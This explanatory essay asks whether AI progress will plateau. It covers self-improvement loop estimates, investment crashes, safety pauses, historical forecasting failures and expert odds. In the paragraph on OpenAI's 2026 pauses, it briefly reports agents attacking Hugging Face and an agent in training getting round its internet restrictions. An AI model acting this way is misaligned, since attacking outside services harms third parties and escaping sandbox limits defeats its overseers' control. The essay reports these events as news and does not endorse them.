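If AI improves AI research, and the research produces better AI, progress might keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of people. That would make a plateau caused by a shortage of either much less likely. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by a researcher at METR, work out how strong the loop would have to be. In slightly simplified notation, their condition is

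a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The effect of existing algorithms on the rate at which researchers find new ones is a, which is usually below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The loop through AI has two parts: b, the effect of more capable AI on research, and c, the effect of better algorithms on AI's capability.

If the total is 1.2, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises by about 15% each time efficiency doubles. If it is 0.6, the growth rate falls by about 24% each time. The total can also change, and it will fall if research comes to depend on something AI can't provide, such as human judgment or compute for experiments.

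Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive, which means productivity doubles about every five points. From engineers' reports about coding agents, they estimate that each point currently makes research about 9% more productive, a doubling about every eight points.

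By this estimate, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. Naam thinks it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. He stresses how much AI still depends on people. OpenAI's models completed unaided only 86% of the research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. In Anthropic's chart of who does its research, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of tasks but completes none of them autonomously.

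The disagreement between 1.7 times and 10 times gives a fair idea of how little anyone knows about the loop. The 9% figure comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, which are probably too high. But Cunningham and colleagues published it in September, before METR's study, and say the figure has been rising. If Cotra's inference is even roughly right, AI's effect on research at Anthropic has grown a lot since coding agents appeared.

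A self-improvement loop that is too weak to sustain itself is poor evidence for a plateau in any case. Whether the loop can sustain itself determines what would happen if compute and human effort stopped growing. As long as companies keep adding both, progress can be very fast even with a weak loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a measure like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which shows whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Progress can be rapid when this number is below 1, and it can look ordinary for a while after the number rises above 1.

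Naam expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but he doubts that it will suddenly explode to superintelligence. People who cite his argument as evidence for a plateau are therefore not using it as he intended.

### Running out and being stopped

AI progress could also stop while companies were still technically able to continue. Investors might refuse to pay, companies might agree to pause, or governments might forbid further training.

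An investment crash is the most likely of the three to surprise people, because companies are building data centres now for revenue they expect later. If that revenue disappoints, lenders could withdraw within months. Anyone who bought a bankrupt company's chips cheaply could still use them to train models. But AI chips go out of date within several years, unlike the optical fibre left over from the telecoms crash of 2001. A crash would therefore slow the field's growth somewhat, and a long one would also shrink the useful stock of computing power.

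OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause other training and use of its most capable models wherever they worked with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters, but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November.

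These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop training for safety, but they were far too short to produce a plateau. Data centre construction and research continue during a pause, so the company may have more compute and ideas to use when it resumes.

An agreement among companies could last longer. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. METR was inside Anthropic at the time, and its figure of twice the earlier pace is for October, so a company can evidently support a slowdown before slowing down itself.

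A law could bind companies that would rather not stop. Tadepalli thinks his analysis favours rules that restrict compute for research, because such compute helps drive the speed-up. These rules would slow the discovery of new algorithms as well as the training of new models. They would have to cover every company near the frontier, and governments would need a way to tell research from the ordinary use of AI, since both run on the same chips.

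Someone who expects AI to stall for one of these reasons is making a forecast about investors or politics, and needs evidence about them. Diminishing returns from larger models have little bearing on whether a parliament will pass a law. A likely pause is also no reason not to worry. Companies and governments will stop AI at a dangerous threshold only if enough people take the danger seriously, so a pause becomes less likely if people relax because they expect one.

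## How earlier predictions fared, and what odds forecasters give now

Forecasters have often predicted that fast trends in AI and other fields would soon level off. Their record helps show how much weight the next such forecast deserves.

### Trends that kept going

The International Energy Agency (IEA) advises governments on energy. In the baseline scenario of its 2018 World Energy Outlook, the world installs less solar power each year, down to 90 gigawatts in 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world installed 593 gigawatts in 2024, according to a pv magazine column by researchers at LUT University in Finland.

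The agency had made the same mistake for years. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how each new edition started from the latest, higher figure and then held yearly installations flat. Even the agency's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, which was far more ambitious than its baseline, had installations peaking in 2040 at 657 gigawatts a year, only about a tenth more than the world installed in 2024.

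In the IEA's defence, the baseline describes what would happen if governments did no more than they had already announced, and governments kept announcing more. But the agency's actual forecasts were also too low. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* reports that the agency raised its forecast for the growth of renewable power by 76% between 2020 and 2022.

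Alexander's other example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* is the United Nations, which kept expecting falling birth rates to level off. In 2008, UN demographers assumed that every country would eventually converge on 1.85 children per woman, with those below that level slowly rising to it. South Korea's rate fell from 1.19 that year to 0.72 in 2023. It has risen slightly since, so the decline may finally have levelled off.

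In both cases the forecasters assumed a levelling-off without identifying anything that would cause one at that point.

### Trends that stalled

The official speed record for aircraft rose from 755 km/h in 1939 to 3,332 km/h in 1965. A Lockheed SR-71 raised it by another 6% in July 1976, and nobody has beaten it since.

Engineers already knew how to go faster. In October 1967 the rocket-powered X-15 reached 7,274 km/h, though the flight didn't count towards the record because a bomber had carried the X-15 into the air. But very fast aircraft were expensive to build and run, and satellites and missiles took over much of the work that air forces had wanted these aircraft to do.

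Alexander thinks a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next step. That is easier to say now than in the 1960s, when Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States were all developing supersonic airliners because they believed airlines would want them. The United States cancelled its project in 1971, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service.

Processor clock speeds, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, stalled for a physical reason. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 38-fold increase. In 2024, its fastest chip reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, only 1.6 times the 2004 speed.

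The power that a transistor uses for switching is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers make transistors 1.4 times smaller in each direction, so that twice as many fit on a chip. The capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4, and the clock can run 1.4 times faster. As long as the voltage also falls by 1.4, each transistor uses half as much power and the chip gets no hotter. By about 2004 engineers could hardly lower the voltage any further, because transistors leak too much current when it is too low. From then on, the same step would have doubled the chip's heat.

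In February 2001 Pat Gelsinger, a senior executive at Intel, correctly predicted this, including its cause and rough date. He warned that on current trends a chip would soon give off as much heat for its size as a nuclear reactor. Only two months earlier, Intel had said it expected 10-gigahertz processors within five to ten years.

Computers kept getting more powerful after clock speeds stalled. Designers used the extra transistors to do many calculations at once, and companies now train AI on chips of this kind. Someone who correctly predicted the stall would have been badly wrong to conclude that computing power would level off too.

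### A test on 53 technologies

We can't infer from these examples how often trends stall, because people choose them to make a point. Alexander collected cases in which forecasters expected a plateau too early, but cases of the opposite mistake are just as easy to find. For example, forecasters underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by a factor of about three for several decades.

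That last case comes from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which tested trend extrapolation on technology costs. Farmer and Lafond started with yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, industrial chemicals and beer, and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, leaving 53.

For each technology, they picked a past date, took the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years, and assumed it would continue. They then compared these forecasts with the real cost in each of the next 20 years. Repeating this from every possible starting date gave them 6,391 forecasts.

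In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock. The expected squared error of a forecast then grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term is there because shocks accumulate. The second reflects any error in the estimated trend, which adds to the total every year. With seven years of data, which is about what METR has for AI, the typical error at two years is 1.5 times the error at one year. At five years it is 2.7 times as large, and at ten years 4.6 times.

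The actual errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if the shocks were independent. Good years for a technology tend to come in runs, which can make the trend look steeper than it is.

Despite this, extrapolation worked reasonably well. Technologies sometimes changed course, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied, but Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias over shorter periods. This is moderate evidence against expecting a trend to bend within a few years just because all trends bend eventually.

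The method probably makes trends look more durable than they are. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by looking at each one's whole history, including the years their forecasts were supposed to predict. A technology that improved for ten years and then got worse could therefore drop out of the test. They also measured costs, which may behave differently from AI capabilities.

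They found that faster-improving technologies were also harder to predict. If AI time horizons followed the same pattern, a two-year forecast based on the seven-month doubling time would typically be wrong by about 2½ doublings, most of the gap between 16 hours and a working month. Time horizons would have roughly a one-in-six chance of doubling less than once in two years, and the same chance of doubling nearly six times or more. This extrapolates the pattern beyond almost all their data, and METR's trend has so far been steadier than the pattern would predict.

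Solar power also illustrates how extrapolation can fail. Farmer and Lafond noted that if past growth continued, solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, while in an optimistic IEA scenario it would supply 16% of electricity by 2050. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of its total energy. The extrapolation was far too high, though the IEA's figure for 2050 now looks too low. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

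### Predictions that AI would stall

Marcus made the best-known prediction of this kind in his 2022 Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that AI might already be reaching the limits of scaling, and cited research in which larger models improved little at truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one example, he and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story in which someone poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking the mixture and dying.

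The essay gives no measure, threshold or date, so nobody can score it precisely. Marcus now says it was about the limits of pure scaling, and he told Communications of the ACM that it explained why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence. That is a fair reading, since the essay recommends combining neural networks with symbolic software. But read that way, the essay doesn't predict that AI as a whole will stall.

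Marcus has given similar warnings for a long time. In 2018 he wrote in *Deep Learning* that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and said he had anticipated this in 2012. Two years after the Nautilus essay, he said in *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he would raise the same concerns again.

In November 2024, the doubts came from inside the industry. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from training ever larger models on text had levelled off. Many readers took these reports to mean that AI progress in general was slowing.

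GPT-5's release in August 2025 renewed doubts about AI progress. Landymore writes in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that it scored only slightly better than its predecessor on benchmarks, and that many users liked talking to it less. A month later, Zvi (2025) argued against these doubts in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*.

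The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough check on these episodes:

| Date | Leading model | Score | Average pace since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 | |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 10 points a year |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 11 points a year |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 16 points a year |

Progress did not stall after either episode. In the 21 months after December 2024, the best score rose by about 24 points, compared with 17 in the 21 months before.

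The reports about Orion were probably right about the method used to train it, and wrong only as a forecast for AI as a whole. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and it made little impression. By then companies were getting large gains from reasoning models instead.

One sceptic made a much more testable prediction when he publicly bet Daniel Kokotajlo that METR's time horizons would plateau before reaching eight hours. He argued that longer tasks would require an AI system to build up a sophisticated understanding of the problem, which he thought language models couldn't do. He specified a measure, a ceiling and a cause, while most plateau claims lack at least one of these.

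After Claude Opus 4.5's result, he wrote that he would probably lose. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached around 12 hours. Even the low end of the range for Claude Mythos Preview is above eight hours, so his prediction is very unlikely to hold.

Another sceptic in the same discussions said that horizons could well pass eight hours, but that performance on real work would fall further behind. That prediction has done better, although OpenAI's figures for its research agents support it at an 80% success rate but not at 50%.

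### Predictions that AI would move faster

Forecasters have also expected too much of AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Six years later, Nautilus noted that deep learning hadn't replaced a single radiologist.

*AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which they fix real software bugs. The best models scored about 75% that summer. The forecast's authors found that, overall, progress in 2025 ran at 65% to 75% of the predicted pace.

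How reassuring this is depends on how far away the predicted danger was. In the scenario, AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028. At 75%, it would happen in November 2027. This calculation is crude because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI does more of the research, but progress this much slower than predicted would delay the milestone by about a year at most.

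Anthropic made a bolder forecast to the US government in March 2025, that AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. There is still a little time left, but current agents fail at half a day's research more often than they succeed, so they don't yet meet that standard.

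Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, both overestimated and underestimated AI progress within a year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025), he writes that he had thought it plausible for time horizons to reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was little more than two hours. In response, he lowered his chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

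He then predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days. At that rate, the best system would have reached roughly nine hours on METR's newer tasks by May 2026, but METR measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that month. The eight-hour system he had been expecting probably came in February 2026, six months late.

Simple extrapolation also underestimated progress over this period. At the average doubling time in METR's original paper, horizons would have grown about 2.4-fold in the next nine months. They grew about sixfold, according to a note for METR by one of the paper's main authors. Cotra soon found her January forecast too conservative. By March, she believed agents could already do some kinds of software work that would take a person more than a hundred hours.

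Predictions of an early stall have failed on the main measures of capability, but the boldest predictions about what AI would do in the world have mostly been too early.

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a trend lasts 20 years, and every year a commentator predicts that it will end within twelve months. The commentator is wrong 19 times and then right. The 19 failures would have happened even if the trend was certain to end eventually, so they are not evidence that it will last forever.

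Someone who predicts every year that the trend will continue has the opposite record, with 19 successes followed by one failure. That looks much more impressive, but this forecaster doesn't warn of the trend's end either.

The failures do tell us how much notice to take of the next prediction. Say that the chance of a stall in any given year is 10%. If a commentator predicts one every year regardless, hearing the prediction again leaves the chance at 10%. Now take a commentator who predicts a stall in 90% of the years when one is coming and in 20% of other years. A warning from this person raises the chance to one in three, since

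0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3

To tell the two commentators apart, we need to know in which years they didn't predict a stall. A sceptic who sometimes says "not yet" therefore deserves more attention than one who has been predicting a stall since 2012. Optimists who sometimes lengthen their timelines, as Greenblatt did, likewise deserve more attention than those who never do.

A failed prediction is more informative when the forecaster named a cause. If the cause never appeared, the argument is still untested, but if it appeared and progress continued anyway, it isn't enough to stop progress by itself. For example, larger models trained on text did disappoint in late 2024, and the index then rose faster than before.

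Each further year of growth also slightly lowers the chance of an imminent stall, by the reasoning behind Lindy's law. This effect depends on how long the trend has lasted, so a hundred failed predictions of its end in one year are no stronger evidence than one.

### Current odds

Official bodies mostly decline to give probabilities. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it as plausible that progress will slow or plateau by 2030, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically. According to the report, shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and AI's help with AI research could speed it up.

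In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, published four scenarios for 2030. In them, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD treats all four as plausible but doesn't say how likely each one is.

A government can use scenarios of this kind to check whether its plans would work in every case. They can't support a claim that a plateau is likely, since a scenario can count as plausible whether its chance is 3% or 40%, and having four scenarios doesn't mean each has a one-in-four chance. A scenario in which AI stalls at its late-2025 level is already out of date, because the best systems have improved a great deal since then.

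In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, expert panelists gave, on average, a 28% chance of slow progress by 2030, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much. They gave a 23% chance of rapid progress, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The slow scenario is the closest to a plateau, but AI could keep improving throughout it.

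In April and May 2026 the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To meet its demanding standard, AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. Together, these answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2050.

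The remaining 20% covers more than a plateau, including futures in which governments ban the technology, a war destroys the chip factories, or AI keeps improving but stays bad at one or two occupations. The standard is also far higher than many of the thresholds for danger.

These odds summarise the experts' judgment, not a model's output, so nobody can trace them to an assumption about chips or algorithms. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to move the dates earlier, but how much earlier depends on whether rapid gains on tests carry over to whole occupations, and so far they have done so slowly.

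Bengio has been more direct when speaking for himself than the report he chairs. He told The Guardian, in remarks Landymore quotes, that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" if researchers meet a difficulty they don't foresee and can't quickly solve. His main worry about a stall was a financial crash, because investors have put in huge sums on the assumption that progress will continue. But he thought a stall was unlikely, calling it a "minority scenario", and expected AI to keep advancing.

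He gave no number, and people use "unlikely" for anything from about 5% to 40%. His reason for taking a stall seriously also rests on a difficulty nobody has identified yet, so no forecaster can model it. That reason justifies assigning some probability to a plateau even when every known input looks sufficient, but nobody can use it to predict which year the plateau would come or which abilities it would affect.
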